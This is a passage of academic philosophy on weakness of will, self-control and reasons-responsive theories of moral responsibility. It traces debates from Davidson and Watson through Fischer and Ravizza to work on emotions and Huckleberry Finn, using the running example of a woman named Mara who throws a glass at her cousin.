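1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she does either of them intentionally.
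2. If she judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their judgment of what is better.

Suppose a woman judges that it would be better to go home than to have another drink. By principle 2, she wants to go home more than she wants the drink. By principle 1, she will go home if she intentionally does either. But according to principle 3, such people sometimes stay and drink. Socrates would have dropped principle 3, but Davidson kept all three and argued that they are consistent because the word "judgment" covers two things.

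Davidson distinguished conditional judgments, which are relative to a set of reasons, from unconditional judgments that one option simply is better. He compared this to reasoning about probability. A falling barometer makes rain likely, but someone who accepts this has not yet concluded that it will rain, since there may be other evidence. Principle 2 is about unconditional judgments, while the weak-willed person acts against a conditional one. The woman judges that all the reasons she has considered, taken together, favour going home, but she judges unconditionally that having the drink is better. She is irrational, because people ought to act on the judgment that all their reasons support, but she does not contradict herself.

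This removes the contradiction, but Davidson still cannot allow that the woman concludes outright that she had better go home and then intentionally orders a drink while believing that she is free to leave. Many people would say that they have done just that. His solution also leaves open whether she could have gone home, because Principle 1 concerns only her belief that she was free to, and she might have been wrong.

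### Watson's doubt about weakness

Watson took up that question in "Skepticism about Weakness of Will" (1977). He too imagined a woman who has a drink that will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. Hieronymi's *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (2007) quotes his three versions of the story. The reckless drinker knows the risk and thinks the drink is worth it. The weak drinker judges that she should not have it, but has it anyway. The compulsive drinker makes the same judgment, but her desire is irresistible.

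Most people would say that a weak drinker, unlike a compulsive one, could have resisted. Watson asked why the weak drinker did not resist if she could have. If she chose not to, having judged that she ought to, she must have decided that this drink was worth it after all, which would make her reckless rather than weak.

Watson next considers that she may have tried to resist, but not hard enough. If she thought a greater effort was not worth making, she is again reckless. If she underestimated how much effort she would need, she made a mistake about herself, which is a different fault from weakness. The only remaining explanation Watson sees is that she was unable to resist, which is equally true of the compulsive drinker.

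Watson still distinguished the weak drinker from the compulsive one, but he did so by the normal degree of self-control that society expects its members to develop. The weak drinker gives in to a desire that a person with normal self-control would have resisted, while the compulsive drinker gives in to one that would have overcome such a person too. We may blame the weak drinker if she could and should have developed the self-control she lacks.

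If this is right, Mara may not have been compelled even if she was unable to keep her arm still, since most people who are insulted at dinner do not throw glasses. Her fault would be that she never learned to control her temper. This is a form of tracing, and as with other forms, we seem to be blaming her for the wrong thing. The same desire would also count as weakness or compulsion depending on whether most people in her country could resist it.

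The weakest step in Watson's argument is the claim that if the drinker chose not to resist, she must have changed her mind. Anyone who thinks that people can drink against their judgment will probably think they can also choose, against their judgment, not to resist. Watson might ask for an explanation of that choice, but the lack of one would not show that the drinker was unable to resist.

### Smith's three drinkers

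In *Rational Capacities*, Michael Smith (2003) tried to say what an unused ability is. Hieronymi sets out his argument, which starts with a man called John, who fails to answer a question during a philosophical discussion. In one version, the answer comes to him on the drive home, and he thinks, "Of course!" In another, he finds it only after reading some papers on the subject. It seems that the first John, whom Smith calls Blanking John, could have answered at the time, and that the second, Ignorant John, could not.

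Smith concludes that no single possibility can show that someone has a capacity. Blanking John might easily have thought of the answer, but so might a third man, Fluky John, who lacks the capacity and whose answers come in lucky flashes he can't explain. Blanking John has the capacity because he would have answered correctly if the questioner had worded the question differently, asked it a little later or asked something similar, and because a single feature of his mind explains all of these successes. Ignorant John and Fluky John would have failed nearly every time.

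Smith applies this to the three drinkers. The reckless drinker has a false belief about what she should do. We may blame her if she had the capacity to form the true one, which depends on whether she would have formed true beliefs on many similar occasions with similar evidence. If self-hatred she cannot acknowledge or get rid of would have spoiled her judgment on those occasions too, he excuses her. The weak and compulsive drinkers both have the true belief, but only the weak one has the capacity to bring her desires into line with it, so of these two we may blame only her.

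Smith can therefore answer Watson's question about why the weak drinker did not resist. Sometimes part of the explanation is that she failed to think about what happened last time, but there may be no similar explanation for that failure. She simply blanked, as John did, and the fact that only brain science could explain this further does not show that she lacked the capacity to resist.

His argument also shows that asking what Mara would have done if a baby had been in her cousin's lap is too crude a test. The sight of the baby might have startled her out of her anger. To learn whether she could control herself while angry, we should keep the anger and vary details such as the wording of the insult, the weight of the glass or the person sitting next to her cousin. If she would have held back in most of these cases, she had the capacity to control herself. She then resembles the weak drinker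 if she knew as she threw the glass that she shouldn't, and the reckless one if she thought at that moment that he deserved it.

Hieronymi doubts that blame depends on this sort of capacity. Someone may have a heart attack even though her heart is in good enough condition that she would not have had one in many similar situations. This doesn't show that it was up to her whether she had the attack. Likewise, if the drinker's capacity failed that evening for no reason that she could have known about, it is hard to see how she could have avoided the failure.

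Hieronymi adds that if blame is a response to how little someone cares about others, Smith seems to excuse some people who are more blameworthy than those he would blame. Suppose Mara has kept her temper at forty dinners and thrown something at one. The forty dinners suggest that she had the capacity to control herself, so on Smith's view we may blame her. But they also make the throw look like a slip, which is a reason to blame her less. A woman who throws something every time may lack that capacity, and Smith would then excuse her, although she seems to care less about the people she hurts.

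These objections refute the claim that only capacity matters, but not the weaker claim that it matters at all. As with Hume's account of hasty acts, we can learn about a woman's character from the fact that she regularly smashes glasses, but not whether she could have stopped herself.

### Holton on broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had confused weakness of will with akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment about what is best. He defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. A smoker who thinks she ought to quit, but has never resolved to, is akratic each time she lights a cigarette, but she is not weak-willed, because she breaks no resolution. A man who has resolved not to drink in January may persuade himself on the tenth that one glass would be best. If he drinks it, he is weak-willed but not akratic, because he is acting on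 his present judgment.

In *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2012), Joshua May and Holton tested how people ordinarily use the term. They concluded that neither akrasia nor Holton's earlier account fully matches this usage. They suggested that several factors affect whether people call someone weak-willed, and that no single one defines the term.

The distinction still helps with Watson's argument. He said that a drinker who decides the drink is worth it has become reckless. If she had resolved that afternoon to stop at one, she has also abandoned that resolution under the temptation it was meant to withstand. This is a recognisable kind of weakness, even though she now acts as she thinks best. The distinction fits Mara less well, because even if she had resolved to keep her temper, she probably had no time to reconsider before she broke her resolution.

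### Resisting one's strongest desire

Davidson's first principle also creates a puzzle about people who succeed in controlling themselves. Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, describes Sally, who is on a diet when a waiter brings the desserts. If she most wants the key lime pie, she will eat it, and nothing will move her to resist. If she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do so without needing willpower. Willpower therefore seems either impossible or unnecessary.

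Sally could easily have avoided the restaurant, so the puzzle concerns only self-control at the moment of temptation. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argued that self-control at that moment is not something a person does. If Sally is lucky or has trained herself well, she finds herself thinking of the pie as a lump of fat, and her desire for it weakens. Alfred Mele argued that she can do something, because she can tell herself to stop while reaching for the pie. She may want to give herself that order more than she wants not to, even while she wants the pie more than she wants to keep to her diet.

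Sripada thinks people can do more than either view allows. In his example, Mike is terrified of dogs, and his employer's Labrador comes up and paws at his legs. For several minutes he wants to run more than anything else, but he makes himself stay on the sofa and never even begins to get up. Sripada explains this by dividing the mind into a deliberative system and an emotional one, each producing its own desires to act. Only the deliberative desires determine whether a person uses willpower, so Mike's fear can make his effort harder, or make it fail, but does not determine whether he makes it. A fairly weak desire can therefore set off a process strong enough to block a stronger desire, much as light pressure on a brake pedal can stop a heavy car.

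Julia Haas, in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, replies that this account lacks a rule for settling conflicts between the two systems. On the models from neuroscience that she favours, the systems compete and the winner alone determines what the person does, so people always act on whichever desire is strongest once the competition is over. They can control very strong desires, but never the strongest. Part of this dispute seems to be about what "strongest" means. Mike resisted his strongest desire if that means the one he felt most intensely. But if the strongest desire is by definition the one that wins, nobody can resist it, and as Watson noted, saying that someone acted on a desire because it was the strongest then explains nothing.

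Sripada also describes Mack, who has the same fear as Mike but runs away from a dog in the street before he has thought. His fear leaves him no chance to consider using willpower, rather than outweighing his reasons for using it. Mara may have been in the same position. If so, the question is whether she could have stopped herself without first deliberating.

### Self-control as a skill

More recent work suggests that she could have. In *The atoms of self-control*, Sripada (2020) argues that an emotion or a craving affects what people do largely through a stream of brief impulses, each of which pulls their attention, thoughts or movements in some direction. Such an impulse typically produces its response within some hundreds of milliseconds, but people can block it. In one laboratory task, people press a button whenever they see a letter other than X. Because X is rare, they get into the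 habit of pressing and have to suppress it when an X appears. Sripada holds that self-control consists of skilled sequences of such small acts. Mike has to perform many of them to stay on the sofa, whereas Mara may have needed only one.

People can sometimes control themselves within a second, but the fact that calm people succeed at a task like this does not show that Mara could have stopped in time.

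Bermúdez (2021), in *The skill of self-control*, adds that people choose and adjust their methods as they go. For example, a man saving for a house sees a rare Burgundy on sale. He imagines opening the door of his new home, then tries looking at his shopping list, and finally calls his husband, who tells him to leave the bottle alone. The choice of method can make a large difference. In Walter Mischel's experiments, young children could have one treat at once or two if they waited. Children waited less than five minutes on average when told to think about how chewy and sweet a marshmallow was, about thirteen when told to think of it as a fluffy cloud, and seventeen when told to imagine it was only a picture.

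This offers a solution to the puzzle, since a person need not overpower her strongest desire if she can weaken it. But it does not fully explain what moves her to begin. If the man wants the wine more than anything else, something must still make him look at his list. Sripada has an answer, if the mind is divided in the way he thinks.

Bermúdez also argues that the better people become at self-control, the less they use it, because they learn to stop temptations from arising. This is a serious problem for the exercise requirement, which holds that a free act has to come from deliberation and self-control. Suppose that Mara spends years mastering her temper, until an insult at dinner no longer makes her want to throw anything. She then passes her cousin the salt without deliberating or holding herself back. The requirement implies that mastering her temper has made her less free.

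## Freedom as the capacity to respond to reasons, since 1980

Under the capacity requirement, mastering her temper does not make Mara less free, because she gains an ability to act on good reasons and keeps it even when insults no longer tempt her to throw anything. Since 1980, several compatibilists have tried to say exactly what this ability is and how much of it a person needs.

### Wolf's asymmetry

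Frankfurt and Watson held that people act freely when they endorse or value what moves them. The American philosopher Susan Wolf objected that people's upbringing may have left them unable to form better values. In 1987 she imagined JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raises him to be just like himself. JoJo grows up to have people tortured on a whim and wholly approves of what he does. Wolf thought he was not responsible, because he could not see that his actions were wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) that responsible people must be able to form their values "on the basis of what is True and Good".

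Good and bad acts then have to meet different conditions, as Wolf had argued in *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980). Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free even if she could not have done anything else, but someone who does wrong is free only if she could have done otherwise. Acting well for good reasons shows that a person can follow them, while acting wrongly leaves open whether she can. Ordinary praise fits this quite well, since we can say that a gentle man could not hurt a fly and still give him credit for his gentleness.

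Suppose Tom cares so much about children that he could not have stayed on the pavement. Van Inwagen can give him credit only if an earlier free choice made him care this much. Wolf can praise him without such a choice, as long as he leapt for the child's sake. She can blame Mara only if Mara could see that an insult is no reason to injure someone, and could act accordingly.

According to *Freedom and Reason*, Wolf asks why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than goodness and truth. An incompatibilist might answer that without this ability Tom's goodness is only good luck, just as JoJo's wickedness is bad luck. Wolf can reply that Tom's upbringing gave him an ability while JoJo's took one away, but that difference, though real, doesn't make Tom any less lucky.

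In 1980 Wolf also held that a wrongdoer is responsible only if nothing determined her to do wrong, so determinism would rule out blame but not praise. Her later view leaves more room for blame. *Freedom and Blameworthy Actions* attributes to her and R. Jay Wallace the claim that our ability to control ourselves by reflection is metaphysically modest, and that we could have it even in a deterministic world.

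### Wallace's powers of reflective self-control

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace divides this ability into the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to govern one's behaviour by them. He calls these the powers of reflective self-control and argues, on grounds of fairness, that moral responsibility requires them. When we hold someone to a moral demand, we are prepared to resent or punish her for breaking it. This would be unfair if she could not understand the demand or comply with it.

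Wallace's powers are general, like the ability to swim, which a swimmer keeps while asleep. Mara has them in this sense, because she controls her temper on most days. But a swimmer who falls into a river and stays asleep cannot use that ability. Wallace accepts that extreme stress can temporarily impair these powers, so we need some way to tell how well Mara's were working when her cousin insulted her.

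### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the most influential book on this approach. They say a person has regulative control if she could have chosen and done something else, and guidance control if she guides her behaviour in a certain way, even if she had no alternative. They think responsibility requires only guidance control.

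They rely on a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, which we can adapt to the case of Mara's letter. Suppose a man called Black wants her to post it. He has secretly put a device in her brain that will make her post it if she shows any sign of changing her mind. She shows none and posts it out of spite, so the device does nothing. She could not have kept the letter, yet she seems fully responsible for sending it.

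Incompatibilists ask how the device could detect in time what Mara is going to do. If determinism makes her choice predictable, they will deny that she is responsible. If her choice is not predictable, perhaps she could still have chosen differently before the device acted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate examples to avoid this dilemma. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, accepts that his case against requiring alternatives is suggestive, not decisive. If his case succeeds, Wolf was wrong to think that a bad act can be free only if the agent could have done otherwise. Wolf might answer that Mara had the ability to keep the letter, and that the device would only have stopped her from using it.

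The example also shows why Fischer and Ravizza talk about mechanisms, by which they mean the processes that lead to acts. With the device in place, Mara would have posted the letter whatever reasons she had, so she herself was not responsive to reasons. But the mechanism that actually led her to post it was her own deliberation, which would have responded to reasons if nobody had interfered. On their theory, someone has guidance control of an act if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

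A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually as she grows up. She must see that her choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly resent or thank her for them, and base both beliefs on the evidence. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* notes that Fischer uses this requirement against Pereboom's first case, in which neuroscientists control Plum directly.

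Fischer and Ravizza's theory holds that people are responsible only if they believe others may fairly resent them. Alfred Mele questioned this requirement with the example of Phil, who becomes a sincere free-will sceptic, loses that belief and so, on the theory, stops being responsible. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza accepted that result and compared Phil to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. In 2006, Fischer was willing to drop the requirement. That seems wise, since it would let a murderer escape blame by first becoming convinced that nobody deserves blame.

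### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza still have to say how responsive to reasons a mechanism must be. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* sets out their three grades of responsiveness. For each grade, we hold the mechanism fixed and vary the reasons.

A mechanism is strongly responsive if the agent would always recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, choose accordingly and act on the choice. This requirement is too strict. A shoplifter who knows he shouldn't steal, but does so from a desire he could have resisted, fails to meet it, as does everyone else who acts against a sufficient reason.

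A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This test is too weak. A shoplifter would pass it even if the only situation in which he would have refrained was one where a teenager was reading a certain novel in the café next door, but he doesn't seem to be in control of his stealing.

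The intermediate grade is moderate responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, set a stricter standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. The agent must be *regularly receptive*, which means that she recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that has some basis in reality and that an outsider who knew her values and beliefs could understand. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give the example of Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he sees no such reason at $1,001 or $2,000, he hasn't understood what is wrong with $1,000. But the agent need only be *weakly reactive*, which means that she would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation.

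Fischer and Ravizza argue that the standards differ because they test different powers. Recognising one reason may be a fluke, so it takes a pattern to show that someone can recognise reasons. But they think a single reaction is enough to show that she can act on the reasons she recognises. Reactivity, they say, is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. This lets them blame weak-willed people, who see clearly what they should do but often fail to do it.

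### A hundred dinners

Some invented figures show how the grades differ. Imagine a hundred situations in which Mara is as angry as she was at dinner and has sufficient reason not to throw the glass. In one her cousin is holding a baby, in another he has just apologised, and in another the glass is an heirloom. The hundred include the real dinner and represent all the possibilities. The table describes four possible versions of Mara.

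| Mara's tendency when angry | Sees the reason | Stops | Grade | Guidance control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees clearly, often stops | 90 | 60 | Moderate | Yes |
| Sees clearly, hardly ever stops | 90 | 1 | Moderate | Yes |
| Sees clearly, never stops | 90 | 0 | None | No |
| Sees and stops only once, because of a green tie | 1 | 1 | Weak only | No |

The two "yes" answers assume that the mechanism is Mara's own and that her ninety recognitions form an understandable pattern. None of the four women is strongly responsive, because Mara threw the glass at the real dinner. The pattern matters more than the number of recognitions. If she saw the reason in only fifty situations, an outsider could follow her thinking if those were the fifty in which the glass would have badly hurt someone, but not if they were scattered at random.

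The second and third rows are the surprising ones. According to the theory, a woman who stops once in a hundred times has as much guidance control as one who stops sixty times, but a woman who never stops has none.

### Degrees of responsibility

Coates and Swenson try to account for the difference between stopping easily and hardly ever stopping. In their example, two friends promise to collect you from the airport and fail to come. Marcia, who is depressed, was struggling to get off the couch, while Thomas wanted to watch a film. Both would have left home for a million dollars, or if the building had been on fire, so both are moderately responsive to reasons. Both are therefore responsible to some extent, but Thomas seems more to blame.

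Their explanation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Two worlds are close if they differ in few or minor ways. The closer the nearest world in which the same mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the more responsible the agent is. Thomas is therefore more responsible than Marcia, because a small difference, such as a duller film, would have got him to the airport, while only something as large as a fire or a fortune would have changed what she did.

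The ability to recognize reasons can vary too. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop, and each would have held back if they had noticed a security camera. They are about equally close to stopping, but Alexandra understands less about why robbery is wrong, so Coates and Swenson consider her less responsible. They add that teenagers also have trouble controlling impulses, which they count as a failure to react to reasons. According to Timpe's *Executive Function, Disability, and Agency* (2016), Jeanette Kennett similarly held that anything that makes self-control harder, such as tiredness or emotional pressure, lessens responsibility. Fischer prefers to say that people are either responsible or not, and that only praiseworthiness and blameworthiness come in degrees, but this makes little difference to how we should treat Mara.

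This explains well why she might be less to blame for the glass than for the letter. Perhaps only something drastic would have stopped her arm, whereas a friend's doubts about one sentence would have kept her from posting the letter. But someone who stops only once in a hundred times may do so in a situation almost identical to the real one. That success could be a fluke, like the answers of Smith's Fluky John, so it seems better to consider how many nearby successes she has as well as how near the nearest is.

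The case is harder if Mara hated her cousin so much that only a million dollars would have kept her from posting the letter. She is then as far from stopping as Marcia was from getting up, yet intense hatred doesn't seem to excuse her as depression does. Coates and Swenson discuss a similar problem about racists who no longer see any reason to treat people equally. They think a racist who dulled his own sensitivity by choosing to think hateful thoughts is not much less responsible as a result. They accept that one who absorbed his views from the slave-owning American South is somewhat less responsible than a racist today. They could treat Mara's hatred in the same way, but it still seems odd to need to know how she came to hate her cousin before we can say that hating him is no excuse.

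### Is anger a mechanism of its own?

When Coates and Swenson imagine the fire, they keep Marcia's depression fixed. They take her mechanism to be depressed practical reasoning, not practical reasoning in general. Fischer and Ravizza assume that every act has a natural mechanism but give no general rule for finding it. In Mara's case, the verdict depends on which mechanism we pick.

If the mechanism was her practical reasoning, she would be calm in most of the test situations and pass easily, and her anger would make no difference to the result. If it was her reasoning while angry, she might pass or fail. If it was anger alone, without reasoning, she would probably fail, and the throw would not be free, as the old tradition held. If we described the mechanism down to the last neuron, it would produce the throw every time in a deterministic world, and by this standard nobody would ever be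 responsible for anything.

Reasoning while angry seems the best choice of mechanism. Ignoring the anger would be unfair to Mara, just as it would be unfair to judge Marcia by what she does when she is well. Treating anger as working without reasoning assumes what the tradition needs to prove, and many philosophers now think emotions themselves respond to reasons. This choice also explains why the baby in her cousin's lap is a poor test, since seeing the baby might have set off a different mechanism.

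It is still unclear how angry Mara must be in the test. Coates and Swenson say that Thomas would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy. We might likewise say that Mara would have held back if she had been slightly less angry. But feeling less angry is not a reason to hold back, so this shows only that a weaker impulse would have been easier to resist.

Fischer and Ravizza's way of testing recognition of reasons also suits slow acts better than fast ones. They imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about real and hypothetical situations and looks for a pattern in her answers. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* draws on autism research to raise a difficulty for this test. In a study by Peterson and Bowler, autistic participants did as well as others when asked what would have happened if some event had not occurred. But among those who passed, only 44% of the autistic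 participants could also tell in a second test that someone else had a false belief, compared with 76% of the comparison group. Peterson and Bowler suggested that the first task gives people the alternative to consider, while the second requires them to think of it themselves.

Whatever this implies about autism, the distinction matters for Mara. If someone asked her whether an insult justifies injuring a person, she would no doubt say no. But the question would prompt the thought she needed at dinner and may have been unable to produce within a second.

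According to Schlosser in *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, she did not need to have that thought to be responsible. He discusses a driver who causes an accident because he habitually overtakes without signalling. The driver was not consciously controlling whether he signalled, but he may be fully responsible because he was able to control it. Schlosser suggests that direct responsibility requires having this ability at the time of the act, but not using it. The driver plausibly had it, since he could have remembered to signal at any point as he approached the other car, but Mara had much less time.

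### Does one success prove an ability?

Mele also described Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house for ten years. He misses his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire, and if the house had been burning, he would have gone out and attended. Fred therefore has a moderately responsive mechanism, and Fischer and Ravizza must say that he is responsible for missing the wedding, but Mele doubted that he was.

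Fischer and Ravizza replied that Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, which makes him importantly different from someone whose brain a scientist controls. They called him responsible but were not inclined to blame him, because responsibility only makes a person a candidate for praise or blame. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't help us much with Mara. If she would have stopped only at the sight of a gun, and is responsible but perhaps not blameworthy, we still need to know when she becomes blameworthy, which they left for later work.

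The claim that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any other also looks doubtful. A stiff switch that moves under a hard push may not move under a light one, and Fred's reaction to a fire does not show that he can react to a wedding invitation. McKenna proposed in 2005 that a mechanism should have to react to sufficient reasons in more than one situation, though not as regularly as it recognises them. Mele pointed out to him that it is difficult to say how many more. By 2006 Fischer was open to such a change. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", in which reactions to very remote reasons such as a fire might not count, but he did not say where the borders of these spheres are.

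This change seems necessary. The woman in the table who stops once in a hundred times would no longer count as having guidance control, unless the one case in which she stops is very similar to what actually happened. The change would also make the theory vaguer, though probably no vaguer than our ordinary judgments about what people can do.

### From mechanisms to fair opportunity

Some philosophers now ask whether the agent, rather than the mechanism behind her action, is responsive to reasons. McKenna defended this change in a 2013 paper. He had to address the problem that Black's device seems to make Mara unresponsive to reasons. His solution, roughly, is to look at how she responds when she acts from her own resources, so a device that never operates does not make her unresponsive.

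This means we don't have to decide whether anger is a mechanism. It is also closer to how people usually talk, since they ask whether Mara could have stopped, not whether her practical reasoning could have. But we must still decide which facts about her to hold fixed when we imagine her with different reasons, and most importantly whether to hold her anger fixed. This question about her circumstances is easier to understand than the one about mechanisms, but not much easier to answer.

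Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, argue that blame and punishment presuppose that the wrongdoer had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. She has this opportunity if she is *normatively competent* and has *situational control*. Normative competence consists of a cognitive capacity to recognise reasons and a volitional capacity to act on them. Brink and Nelkin consider these capacities equally important, so they would be unlikely to accept a theory that requires a pattern of recognising reasons but only a single instance of acting on them. The idea of situational control comes from criminal law, and they think moral philosophers have neglected it. If a man had threatened to shoot Mara's daughter unless she threw the glass, Mara might have been fully normatively competent, but she would have lacked the situational control needed for a fair opportunity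 to refrain.

Fairness, unlike Fischer's spheres, gives us a reason to set the standard in one place rather than another. It is surely reasonable to expect most adults to keep their arm still, even when they have just been insulted and are that angry. Someone whose anger leaves her almost no chance of stopping has a better claim to be excused, even if a fire would have stopped her. But fairness doesn't settle which of these Mara was, and philosophers who think freedom requires alternatives that determinism rules out will say that in a deterministic world nobody has a fair opportunity to do anything except what she does.

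Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit added in 2015 that people become and remain responsive to reasons partly because others hold them responsible and they expect others to do so. On their view, when Mara's sister tells Mara that she could have stopped, the sister is partly urging her to be someone who can. Likewise, Locke's man can keep his temper in front of a prince partly because he expects other people's judgment, so the prince's presence does more than reveal an ability the man already had.

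This is a plausible account of how children learn to control themselves, and it may well be true of adults. If Mara's family had always laughed off her outbursts, she would probably find it harder to stop, and her sister would then have a good reason to object to the next one. But Mara may have been unable to stop this time even if being blamed helps her to stop in future. A free-will sceptic could therefore agree that her sister should object and still deny that Mara deserved the blame.

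## The case that emotions can guide free action, 1974 to 2026

Reasons-responsiveness theorists mostly treat anger as an obstacle, and ask whether Mara could have held her arm still despite it. Some philosophers think emotions can also help, because a feeling can make someone respond to reasons that her judgment has missed. They think she may then act better, and no less freely, by following the feeling. This is a new objection to premise 3 of the argument about emotion and impulse. The Stoics rejected that premise because they thought every adult emotion contains a judgment, whereas these philosophers think an emotion can be sensitive to reasons even when it contradicts the person's judgment.

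### Huckleberry Finn on the raft

Much of the debate is about an episode in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* that Bennett introduced to philosophers in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they get close to the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. Then Jim says that if he can't buy his children out of slavery he will steal them, which shocks Huck even more.

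Huck decides to turn Jim in and paddles off towards shore, while Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and he says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong because he "hadn't the spunk of a rabbit."

Bennett sees this as a contest between a bad morality and sympathy, by which he means every kind of fellow-feeling. He insists that such feelings are not judgments about what one ought to do. All the reasons Huck can give support his conscience, and Jim's words make him feel sick without giving him an opposing argument. As *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) puts it, sympathy's triumph over morality is, on this view, also a triumph of irrationality over reason.

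Bennett thought people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A sick child may scream and cling to his mother when the doctor comes, but she would be wrong to send the doctor away out of sympathy for her child. Bennett also thought principles help people when their sympathy fails, for example because of anger. Mara felt no sympathy for her cousin at dinner, so she needed a principle. But he thought feelings should be able to correct principles, as when the poet Wilfred Owen's experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist.

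Bennett's account leaves it unclear why Huck deserves any credit. If sympathy is only a feeling that pushes people to act, Huck did the right thing because his sympathy happened to push him that way.

### When judgment leaves something out

Alison McIntyre, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder thought Huck was moved by reasons on Jim's side that he could not state. Jim was his friend and wanted to be free. Huck left these facts out when he judged what he ought to do, but his feelings responded to them. Arpaly and Schroeder called this "inverse akrasia", which means acting against one's judgment of what is best and thereby doing something better. According to Richard Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, they also held that Huck acted for genuinely moral reasons without knowing it.

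This reading suggests an argument that acting against one's better judgment can be more rational than following it:

1. What it is rational for someone to do depends on all the reasons within her reach, not just those she counted when she made up her mind.
2. Her judgment of what is best may leave out some of those reasons, or give them too little weight.
3. Her emotions may respond to the reasons that her judgment left out.
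4. When they do, and those reasons are strong enough, she responds to her reasons better by acting on the emotion than by acting on the judgment.
5. So it is sometimes more rational to act against one's better judgment than to follow it.

Silva (2022), in *Emotions and their Reasons*, describes a housewife who believes in the value of her role and takes pride in it, yet is angry at being confined to the home. Her anger may be a response to something her beliefs leave out. If she walks out while still judging that she ought to stay, she may be acting more sensibly than if she had stayed.

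One objection is that a person who carefully follows a faulty map is rational even though she gets lost. On this view, Huck would likewise have been rational to follow his faulty principles, and doing the right thing is not the same as being rational. This objection would be good if Huck had lacked the information he needed, but he knew that Jim was his friend and longed to be free. He just didn't count these facts as reasons. Defenders of the argument concede that an akratic person is irrational in one respect, because her act conflicts with her judgment. They claim only that she would sometimes be more irrational if she followed her judgment.

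### Was Huck lucky?

James Montmarquet argued that Huck deserves no praise, because he did not believe he should help Jim and so could not have acted on that belief. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this argument by pointing to our everyday moral responses to other people. Montmarquet's requirement does seem too strict, since few people who comfort a crying friend first form the belief that morality requires it.

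In 2020 Zoë Johnson King put the doubt differently. Her principle is that people do a certain kind of thing by accident if they have no idea they are doing it. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, so he does it by accident and, like anyone who does the right thing by accident, earns no moral credit for it.

Holton answers with an example from cycling. To turn right, a cyclist briefly turns the handlebars left, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most cyclists do not know they do this, but it is no accident, because they have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to. The example seems to refute the principle. It also suggests a better test of luck, which is whether the person would reliably do the same thing given the same reasons.

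By that test, it matters what else Huck's sympathy would have made him do. If he would have lied for anyone who flattered him, even a murderer, it was luck that he lied for Jim. But Holton thinks Huck consistently treats Jim as a moral equal, and if so, the lie was not a matter of luck.

Holton nevertheless doubts that Huck was akratic. He argues that someone who always treated his friend as an equal while believing this was simply a mistake would be baffled by his own behaviour. He also cites the version of the episode Twain prepared for an 1895 reading tour, in which Huck says he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." If Huck had no settled judgment when he lied, he did not act against one.

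Arpaly wrote in 2015 that her argument did not depend on reading Twain correctly. She seems right, at least about rational akrasia. Holton accepts that people often act against mistaken judgments and end up doing the right thing. He thinks people rarely act for good moral reasons without any inkling that the reasons are good, but the argument from 1 to 5 doesn't depend on such a person, since the housewife may half suspect that her anger is justified.

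### Emotions as perceptions of value

Premise 3 of that argument needs an account of how an emotion could respond to a reason. Tappolet and the German philosopher Sabine Döring compare emotions to perceptions. When someone is afraid of a dog, it strikes her as dangerous, much as the sky strikes her as blue. Perceptions can also persist when we judge them false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length still look unequal to a person who has measured them. The comparison with perception explains the terrified airline passenger without the Stoics' claim that he keeps changing his mind.

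On this view, Tom could see that the child was in danger and needed help without working it out, just as he could see that the car was moving. Mara heard the remark as an offence, and she may have been right.

Silva objects to the comparison because we ask people to justify their emotions but don't usually ask them to justify what they see. If Mara finds out that she misheard her cousin, she ought to stop being angry, whereas nobody is obliged to stop seeing the two lines as unequal. Silva suggests that an emotion is a felt stance towards something, and that facts can count for or against it directly, whether or not the person reasons well. This view is closer to that of the Stoics, although the stance is something a person feels rather than a proposition she accepts.

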